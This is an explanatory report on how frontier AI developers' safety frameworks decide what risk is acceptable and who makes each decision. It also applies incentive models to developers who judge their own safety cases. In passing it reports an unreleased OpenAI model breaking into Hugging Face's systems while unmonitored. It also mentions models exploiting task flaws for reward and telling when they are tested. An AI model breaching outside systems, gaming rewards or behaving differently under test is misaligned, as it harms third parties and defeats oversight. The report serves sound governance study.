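# Who Decides What Risk Is Acceptable in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

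## What a safety framework is and which decisions it contains

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published safety frameworks since 2023. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on the most severe risks of its models. It sets out which dangers the company tracks (usually help with biological weapons and with large cyberattacks), which findings trigger extra safeguards, and who approves going ahead. The same company writes the policy, trains and tests the models, and earns money from them.

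Any decision to release such a model accepts some risk. "Acceptable risk" here means the level of remaining risk at which a decision-maker lets training, internal use or release go ahead. Developers defend that decision in two kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in several older industries write safety cases, and a few AI developers have begun to do so for particular risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the method was developed for mature technical systems and is less useful where the dangers are numerous or hard to model, since no argument can cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of its models' risks and of whether to continue. Under Anthropic's *Responsible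 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. In practice the two overlap, because a risk report that justifies continuing has to contain something like a safety case.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer declare in advance what level of ability it could handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop. A good policy would set limits, name the protections needed to stay within them, describe the tests that give early warning, commit the developer to pause if protections fell behind, and let outsiders check that all this was happening. METR wrote that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI"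 and called the policies a first step that companies could take before regulation. It also suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it judged its competitors' progress too dangerous, provided it openly told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

METR had been advising companies before it published its post, and Anthropic dates its first policy to 19 September 2023, a week before the post appeared. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that first policy paired capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI released a test version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

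In May 2024, governments secured a pledge from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish frameworks, to say in them when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep risk below that level, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Governments also claimed a role in setting limits, with 27 nations agreeing to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

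Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number. Ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories are on METR's list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are not, although all six had promised a framework by early 2025.

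### Two kinds of threshold

The Seoul pledge let companies choose what their thresholds would measure, and this choice matters a good deal for anyone who later checks a verdict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of threshold.

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as guiding a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must either add safeguards or not proceed.

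A risk threshold sets how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. For example, with invented figures, a threshold might be that releasing the model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack this year by more than one percentage point.

Risk depends on more than a model's capabilities. The same model is more dangerous in a world with many capable terrorists and poor disease surveillance than in one with few terrorists and good surveillance, but a capability threshold doesn't account for the difference. Koessler and colleagues therefore call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. Yet most developers use capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA were the exceptions), while Koessler and colleagues, writing in 2024, saw no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would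 accept. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still describe capability thresholds as the usual criterion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

Both labels and numbers can mislead. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the phrase "risk thresholds" for descriptions of capability. xAI and Magic rely more than most developers on benchmark scores, but even a precise score measures only performance on a test, not how many people might get hurt.

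Few frameworks set risk thresholds, mostly because nobody can yet estimate the risk well. A developer can give a model a set of virology problems and count the right answers. To turn that score into a probability of mass death, it would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail for lack of a laboratory, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how fast a health service would react. Nuclear engineers can use records of how often components fail, but AI developers have little history to draw on. Their estimates tend to come from asking experts, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concedes. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Much of the danger also comes from deliberate misuse, which is hard to estimate because attackers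 change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

Stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe is also difficult for a less technical reason. The developer has to take a position on how much benefit justifies how much harm, and on how much a company should spend to make the harm less likely. A capability threshold lets a developer avoid stating that position explicitly.

Even when a risk threshold is perfectly clear, a company that must keep its estimate under a number has a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) raises the same concern and notes that the underestimate need not be intentional. But setting the number beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it carries is tolerable. It also makes different risks easier to compare, because expected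 deaths from a cyberattack and expected deaths from a pathogen share a unit, whereas "expert-level hacking" and "expert-level biology" do not.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose first deciding how much risk is too much, then using a risk model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to harm, to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is used for day-to-day decisions because testers can measure it. The scheme is sensible, but it depends on someone setting the risk limit first. Developers have tended to start instead by asking which abilities could lead to disaster, paying less attention to how likely that is. An outsider can then see the capability threshold without knowing what level of risk it is meant to prevent. The threshold itself is not always clear either. The Future of Life Institute's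 *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons-related capabilities, and reports that the company shares its working list of concerns only with selected organisations.

### Residual risk and marginal risk

After a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must still decide whether to release it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to proceed if its abilities were well short of the threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. In the second case, the decision depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is a question about residual risk.

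Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted, such as the chance that somebody extracts weapons instructions from a model despite its filters. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold that applies after the capability threshold, and its members define it in very loose terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. What counts as "safe enough" depends mostly on those adverbs, so whoever interprets them has a great deal of discretion.

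Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. For example, if a rival's similar model is already available, marginal risk could be how much more likely an attack becomes when this model is available too. A model whose filters let harmful content through may have high residual risk but almost no marginal risk, if three competing products let through just as much.

Much then depends on the baseline. OpenAI has measured biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model makes possible an outcome that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not. A fixed baseline gives a steady standard, but it may hold back a careful developer while careless ones go ahead. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If every developer lets each release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, measured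 from the level at the time of release, ten releases could raise that chance by a full percentage point without any developer exceeding its limit.

### From test result to approval

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in March 2025 is an example of the early steps. Google tested the model on cyberattack tasks and found a marked improvement on earlier models. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported in the model card, the developer's description of a model and its test results, that performance was strong enough to pass its "early warning alert threshold". Such an alert prompts closer examination but does not by itself forbid anything, and Google released the model. Google had set the alert, run the tests and decided how to respond to the result.

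Anthropic's policy sets out the steps between a test result and an approval. Suppose tests suggest that a new Anthropic model could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon. The policy lists that ability as a threshold. The planned response includes classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), limits on who may bypass them, paid searches for weaknesses, and protection of the model's files against theft. Staff assess the remaining risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves the deployment based on that assessment. Anthropic also publishes a risk analysis of the model if it is significantly more capable than those covered by the company's earlier public analyses.

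The next full risk report then covers the model. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, colleagues look for gaps, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. If Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, it must explain why in the report.

### Five decisions inside one verdict

"The model is safe enough" sounds like a single judgement. In the procedure just described it is the product of five:

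1. Setting the limit: what kind of harm, and how much risk of it, is too much?
2. Choosing and running the tests: what should testers look for, and how hard should they push the model to reveal it?
3. Writing the argument: how do the results and the safeguards add up to a case for going ahead?
4. Judging the argument: is the case good enough?
5. Enforcing the verdict: who makes sure that a "no" stops the release, and that promised safeguards stay in place?

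Different people could make each of these decisions. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than the companies. Setting a limit is a question of values at least as much as of engineering, and the Frontier Model Forum itself holds that the final say on acceptable trade-offs needs public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". Testing, by contrast, requires skill and close access to the model. Weak testing can make a strict limit meaningless, because a model will appear to fall below almost any threshold if testers haven't drawn out its full capabilities. Only seven of the twelve frameworks on METR's list commit to doing so. Eight set conditions for halting development.

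Under Anthropic's current policy, the company makes all five decisions itself. It chose the thresholds. Its staff run the evaluations, with outside testers where it thinks them appropriate, and write the report. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the report, and the same officer oversees compliance. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, although California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law gives the fifth decision some legal backing, but the developer still defines the thresholds.

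Outsiders can take part in a safety decision without making it. A rating is a score or grade that an outside body gives a developer's policies or practices against its own criteria. An external review is an outside body's published opinion on a particular safety case or risk report, and the reviewer cannot block the decision. In an audit, a third party with access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims or its compliance with a standard. In independent adjudication, by contrast, a body that the developer does not control decides whether the safety case is adequate, and its decision binds the developer.

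## What the developers' documents say about who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI both have insiders decide whether a model is safe enough, and neither gives an outside body a binding vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. In some cases they also need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The table shows who makes each of the five decisions at the two companies.

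| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy; the board approves them after consulting the trust | Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat and recommends changes; leadership decides |
| Testing | Staff, with outside testers "as appropriate" | Staff, with outside testers where OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and can find them |
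| Writing the argument | Staff specialists draft the risk report | Staff compile one report on capabilities and another on safeguards |
| Judging the argument | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Enforcing the verdict | Responsible Scaling Officer, with quarterly updates to the board on reported violations | Safety Advisory Group and leadership, with oversight from the board committee |

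### Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on a risk report. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, when they receive the report and the internal criticism of it. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two officers. But the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployments, so that officer could presumably block one by refusing approval.

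The standard they apply is harder to find. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to hold back a model whose required safeguards weren't ready. For each capability threshold, its current policy separately lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, the policy recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard. For a model that could automate AI research, the argument should also cover attackers backed by the strongest states, and malicious insiders up to and including the developer's chief executive, who at Anthropic is also a judge of the argument. Anthropic expects to lead the industry at that level but guarantees no particular degree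 of safety.

Anthropic does commit to explaining its decisions. Each report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. Anthropic could conclude that the risk is high, go ahead anyway, and still comply with the policy if it gave its reasons and got the required approval.

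Who must approve the report depends on the kind of reason Anthropic gives. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model could help terrorists, but argue that three rival models already help them just as much. If that comparison played "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report. If Anthropic argued instead that its filters were good enough, the two officers could approve it alone. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether a comparison with rivals played a major role, although the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy in general.

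Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic must commission an external review only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each find that the public version omits too much. If a model were dangerous only in biology, heavy redaction of its report would not by itself require a review.

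The research threshold is also high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but a chip shortage slowed it by about as much, so that overall progress looked steady, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. That reading is defensible, but it means that the company under review settled a question that helps determine when a review is compulsory without a request from the trust.

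The trust is the strongest check on this discretion. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the trust has been able to require an external review of any risk report. It must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report almost unredacted and may publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential details. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the two officers have usually made their decision. Anthropic writes that it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust finish their own reviews.

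About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own policy. The check covers only procedure, so it could confirm that the right two people signed a report but not whether they should have signed it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no numerical limit on how likely such harm may be. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new kind of route, and the same standard also applies during its development.

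OpenAI also chooses which dangers fall under the framework. In 2025 it set five criteria for its own models, including that a harm must be measurable and that it could not be caused at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. After applying them, OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research. It explained both changes, and some of its reasons are good. For example, building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material, which no chatbot can supply.

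Staff make "sufficiently minimize" more specific by listing the ways a model could cause severe harm, choosing safeguards against each, and setting how effective each safeguard should be. For example, they might measure how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered way around its filters. The framework lists many such measures as examples, but OpenAI does not commit to any of them, so the numbers can differ between releases.

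The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are enough, based on the model's capabilities, the evidence for the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Competitors' models can therefore affect any assessment of residual risk, even if OpenAI never uses its separate competitor clause.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protections, but it cannot block any decision by itself. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and makes the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision and its committee can demand information, but a release does not have to wait for either. At Anthropic,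 by contrast, a designated safety officer has to approve a release.

Testing leaves similar room for judgement. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence before deciding whether it has. This is sensible because a test can be faulty, but it means a high score isn't decisive. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The agreements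 involve outsiders in testing but don't let them decide whether to release a model.

The rule for Critical capability looks stricter. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. The length of a halt therefore depends on how soon OpenAI writes its own standard. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models may have Critical capability in cyberattacks. It required its strictest security for work on them and kept many tasks on hold until those tasks complied.

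The same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework does use the language of risk thresholds, since OpenAI itself now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

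### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for training, a stage before release. OpenAI proposes that a developer should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case "an aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

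Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness at which further work must stop. They should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, to find weaknesses first. They should also keep records of what the models did in storage that nobody can edit.

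OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that each be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

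This is nearly the reverse of the 2025 rule for releases. One objector can stop a training run under the new guidelines, whereas an objector on the Safety Advisory Group has to persuade leadership under the Preparedness Framework. On paper, OpenAI's head of safety would therefore have more power over a training run than over the release of the resulting model. But all the vetoes belong to people who work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

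OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes an overall process in which a model needs to pass a safety review at the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. Staff may take their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" makes this sound looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope.

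### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, committees approve the plan for responding to a model that reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule, which assigns review and approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. But Google introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so the rule doesn't specify which of them must approve a particular plan. When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached its cyberattack alert threshold in 2025, Google's response plan needed approval under this rule.

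Meta and xAI stand out more for the limits they use. Meta uses a comparison with existing tools, and xAI uses benchmark scores. The companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its own five criteria, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Agreement between two frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the two companies reached the same standard independently.

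### When competitors are less careful

A developer that keeps its safeguards while its rivals drop theirs may fall behind without making the world much safer. METR accounted for this in its 2023 proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so in their current rules, but in opposite ways.

OpenAI allows itself to reduce the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that the other developer's model raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards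 can achieve.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its requirements, but they tie its minimum to the behaviour of a careless rival. If the rival has no safeguards, even modest ones count as "more protective". The condition on overall risk should prevent the worst outcomes, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, after the rival's release has already raised the baseline risk. The clause has no approval rule of its own, so leadership would decide under the ordinary procedure.

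Anthropic sets out what it is willing to do alone, then adds stricter promises for favourable circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

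None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It can still pause whenever it likes, which it made explicit in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear.

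OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have opposite effects when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it can loosen its safeguards, so its normal standard stays in place until then. Anthropic's stricter promises apply only when it has proof of how careful its rivals are, and without that proof it has no commitment to delay. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will lack the information to know which scenario it is in. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has described the same difficulty, citing its own pause in training as a costly choice it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

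Both companies also judge their competitors' precautions here. A developer that wants to go ahead has a reason to think poorly of a rival's precautions, and neither procedure gives the rival a right to reply. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring the board and the trust to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, since the trustees hold no stake in the company.

### Who the companies think should decide

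The companies make these decisions themselves, but some have written that they should not make all of them. Anthropic would like third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, choose which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and "determine which such arguments are adequate", because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. If governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to align their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete by being lenient. In the shorter run, auditors or standards bodies might review the arguments under voluntary arrangements. Such third parties would take over the fourth of the five decisions, judging the argument, which Anthropic's own officers make today.

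Researchers at Google DeepMind have made a different concession, that society should decide which harms are severe. Deciding this is part of setting the limit, but it leaves open who judges whether a particular model stays within it. For example, a parliament might declare any event with a thousand deaths severe, while Google still decided whether its safeguards made such an event unlikely enough.

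OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in late 2026. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that OpenAI holds that society must decide where those limits lie. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

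OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. If society set a limit based on perplexity, it would have to rely on the developer to report when a model had reached it.

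### From the rules to the practice

The published rules show who may decide, but little about how those people use their power. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it doesn't promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so readers can't tell how often leadership has overruled the group. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, within limits.

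A rule about who decides can also fail because the company misjudges the facts that should trigger it, so nobody realizes there is a decision to make. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's report of Pachocki's account.

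After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been wise, but Anthropic made that decision itself after missing its own deadline.

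Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the staff who carry out a framework even exist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's published framework would read the same whether or not the team exists.

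## How incentives bear on a developer that judges its own case

The frameworks leave the people who apply them a good deal of discretion, and those people work for a company that gains from a release. Economists have studied this situation in other settings, and two small calculations show most of what their theory implies for AI developers. The first considers how much risk a developer will accept if it sets its own limit. The second supposes that somebody else sets the limit but the developer still chooses the tests used as evidence. All the dollar figures and probabilities are invented for illustration.

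### The limit

Suppose that a developer expects to gain $2bn by releasing an AI model, compared with keeping it back. The model might cause $100bn of harm. If it did, the developer would bear 5% of that harm, or $5bn, and other people would bear the rest. Write p for the probability of the harm. Releasing the model pays as long as the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

p × $5bn < $2bn, so p < 40%.

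Customers also benefit from the model, so the total gain is larger than the developer's $2bn. If it is $6bn, society has an expected net gain only if p × $100bn < $6bn, which means p must be below 6%. When p is between 6% and 40%, the developer has an expected profit but society has an expected loss. At 20%, for example, the developer's expected profit is $1bn and society's expected loss is $14bn.

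The gap arises because the developer gets a third of the gain but bears only a twentieth of the harm. If it bore a third of the harm, its limit would also be 6%. If it bore all the harm, its limit would fall to 2%, and it would hold back some models that are worth releasing.

A developer could bear as little as 5% of the harm it causes simply because a company can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A developer with $5bn to lose is in the same position when it considers a risk of $100bn in harm. Victims may also never sue, perhaps because they can't prove which AI model an attacker used.

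The cap on losses also weakens the developer's reason to spend on safety. Suppose a $400m safeguard would cut the probability of harm from 10% to 5%. It would save society $5bn in expected harm but the developer only $250m, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

The problem is worst for the largest harms. If the harm were $1tn and the developer still had only $5bn to lose, society's limit on acceptable risk would drop to 0.6%, while the developer's would stay at 40%. There may be no problem for harms that a company could pay for in full, but safety frameworks mostly cover larger ones.

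### The evidence

Even if an outsider sets the limit, a developer that decides how to test can still influence whether its model is judged to meet it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, chooses how to investigate, and must report the full result honestly. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

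With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts because each incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

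In a hypothetical AI example with 1,000 models, 800 are "safe", with a 4% chance of causing the $100bn harm, and 200 are "unsafe", with a 24% chance. The developer would like to release them all because it accepts a risk of up to 40%, while society accepts only up to 6% and so wants only the safe ones released. A judge acting for society who can't be sure which kind a model is should require 90% confidence that it is safe, because the chance of harm is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%, which is society's limit.

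The developer's best test never fails a safe model, since a failure would cost it a release and win it nothing. The test also clears some fraction f of the unsafe models. Among all the models it clears, the share that is safe is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2f).

The developer wants f as high as the judge will tolerate. If the judge demands 90% confidence, f = 0.44, so the test clears every safe model and 44% of the unsafe ones, or 89 of the 200. If the judge demands 99% confidence, f falls to 0.04 and only 8 unsafe models pass. If the developer sets the requirement itself, at 80%, then f = 1 and every model passes, so the test makes no difference because everyone was already 80% confident before it.

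Testers can easily produce a test of roughly this kind without falsifying any results. If they don't draw out a model's full abilities, the safe models will still pass, and so will some of the unsafe ones. Few outsiders are in a position to insist on better testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has already chosen.

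Changing who sets the limit and changing who chooses the test are separate remedies, with very different effects in this example. The table is based on the assumption that an outsider's test would be perfect. The last column shows society's expected gain averaged over all 1,000 models, counting unreleased models as zero.

| Who sets the limit | Who chooses the test | Unsafe models released, of 200 | Society's average gain per model |
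|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 200 | −$2bn |
| Developer | Outsider | 200 | −$2bn |
| Outsider, demanding 90% | Developer | 89 | $0 |
| Outsider, demanding 90% | Outsider | 0 | +$1.6bn |

A better test alone achieves nothing here, because the developer is willing to release even a model it knows is unsafe. A stricter limit alone keeps society from losing, but society gains nothing either, because the developer designs the test so that the models it clears carry exactly 6% risk on average.

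The one other option for an outsider who controls only the limit is to demand more confidence than it needs. If it demands 99%, society's average gain rises to about $1.45bn, most of what a perfect test would achieve. But this demand is hard to stick to. If the developer comes back with a case that supports only 95% confidence, the risk is 5%, which is within society's limit, and a judge who considers that case alone will want to approve it. A developer that expects this has no reason to aim for 99%.

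Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on some strong assumptions: both sides start with the same estimate, the judge reasons perfectly, and the developer can tune its test as finely as it likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the prosecutor can withhold results, as long as whatever he reports is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. It is harder to take for granted that the prosecutor knows the starting odds, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies one who does not. No AI developer knows what share of its future models will be unsafe, so none could aim for 44%.

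*Persuasion Bias in Science* gives some experimental support to the prediction that people will pick convenient evidence when they can. It reports a test of a related theory, in which one participant played a researcher seeking approval and another played the evaluator. The participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The precise error rates that such theories yield therefore deserve less trust than the general prediction about picking evidence.

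### Competition and expectation

Both calculations leave out rivals. The $2bn gain is the difference between releasing a model and withholding it, and competition can widen that difference. If the developer would also lose $1bn of existing business to a rival by waiting, the gain from release becomes $3bn and the developer's limit rises from 40% to 60%.

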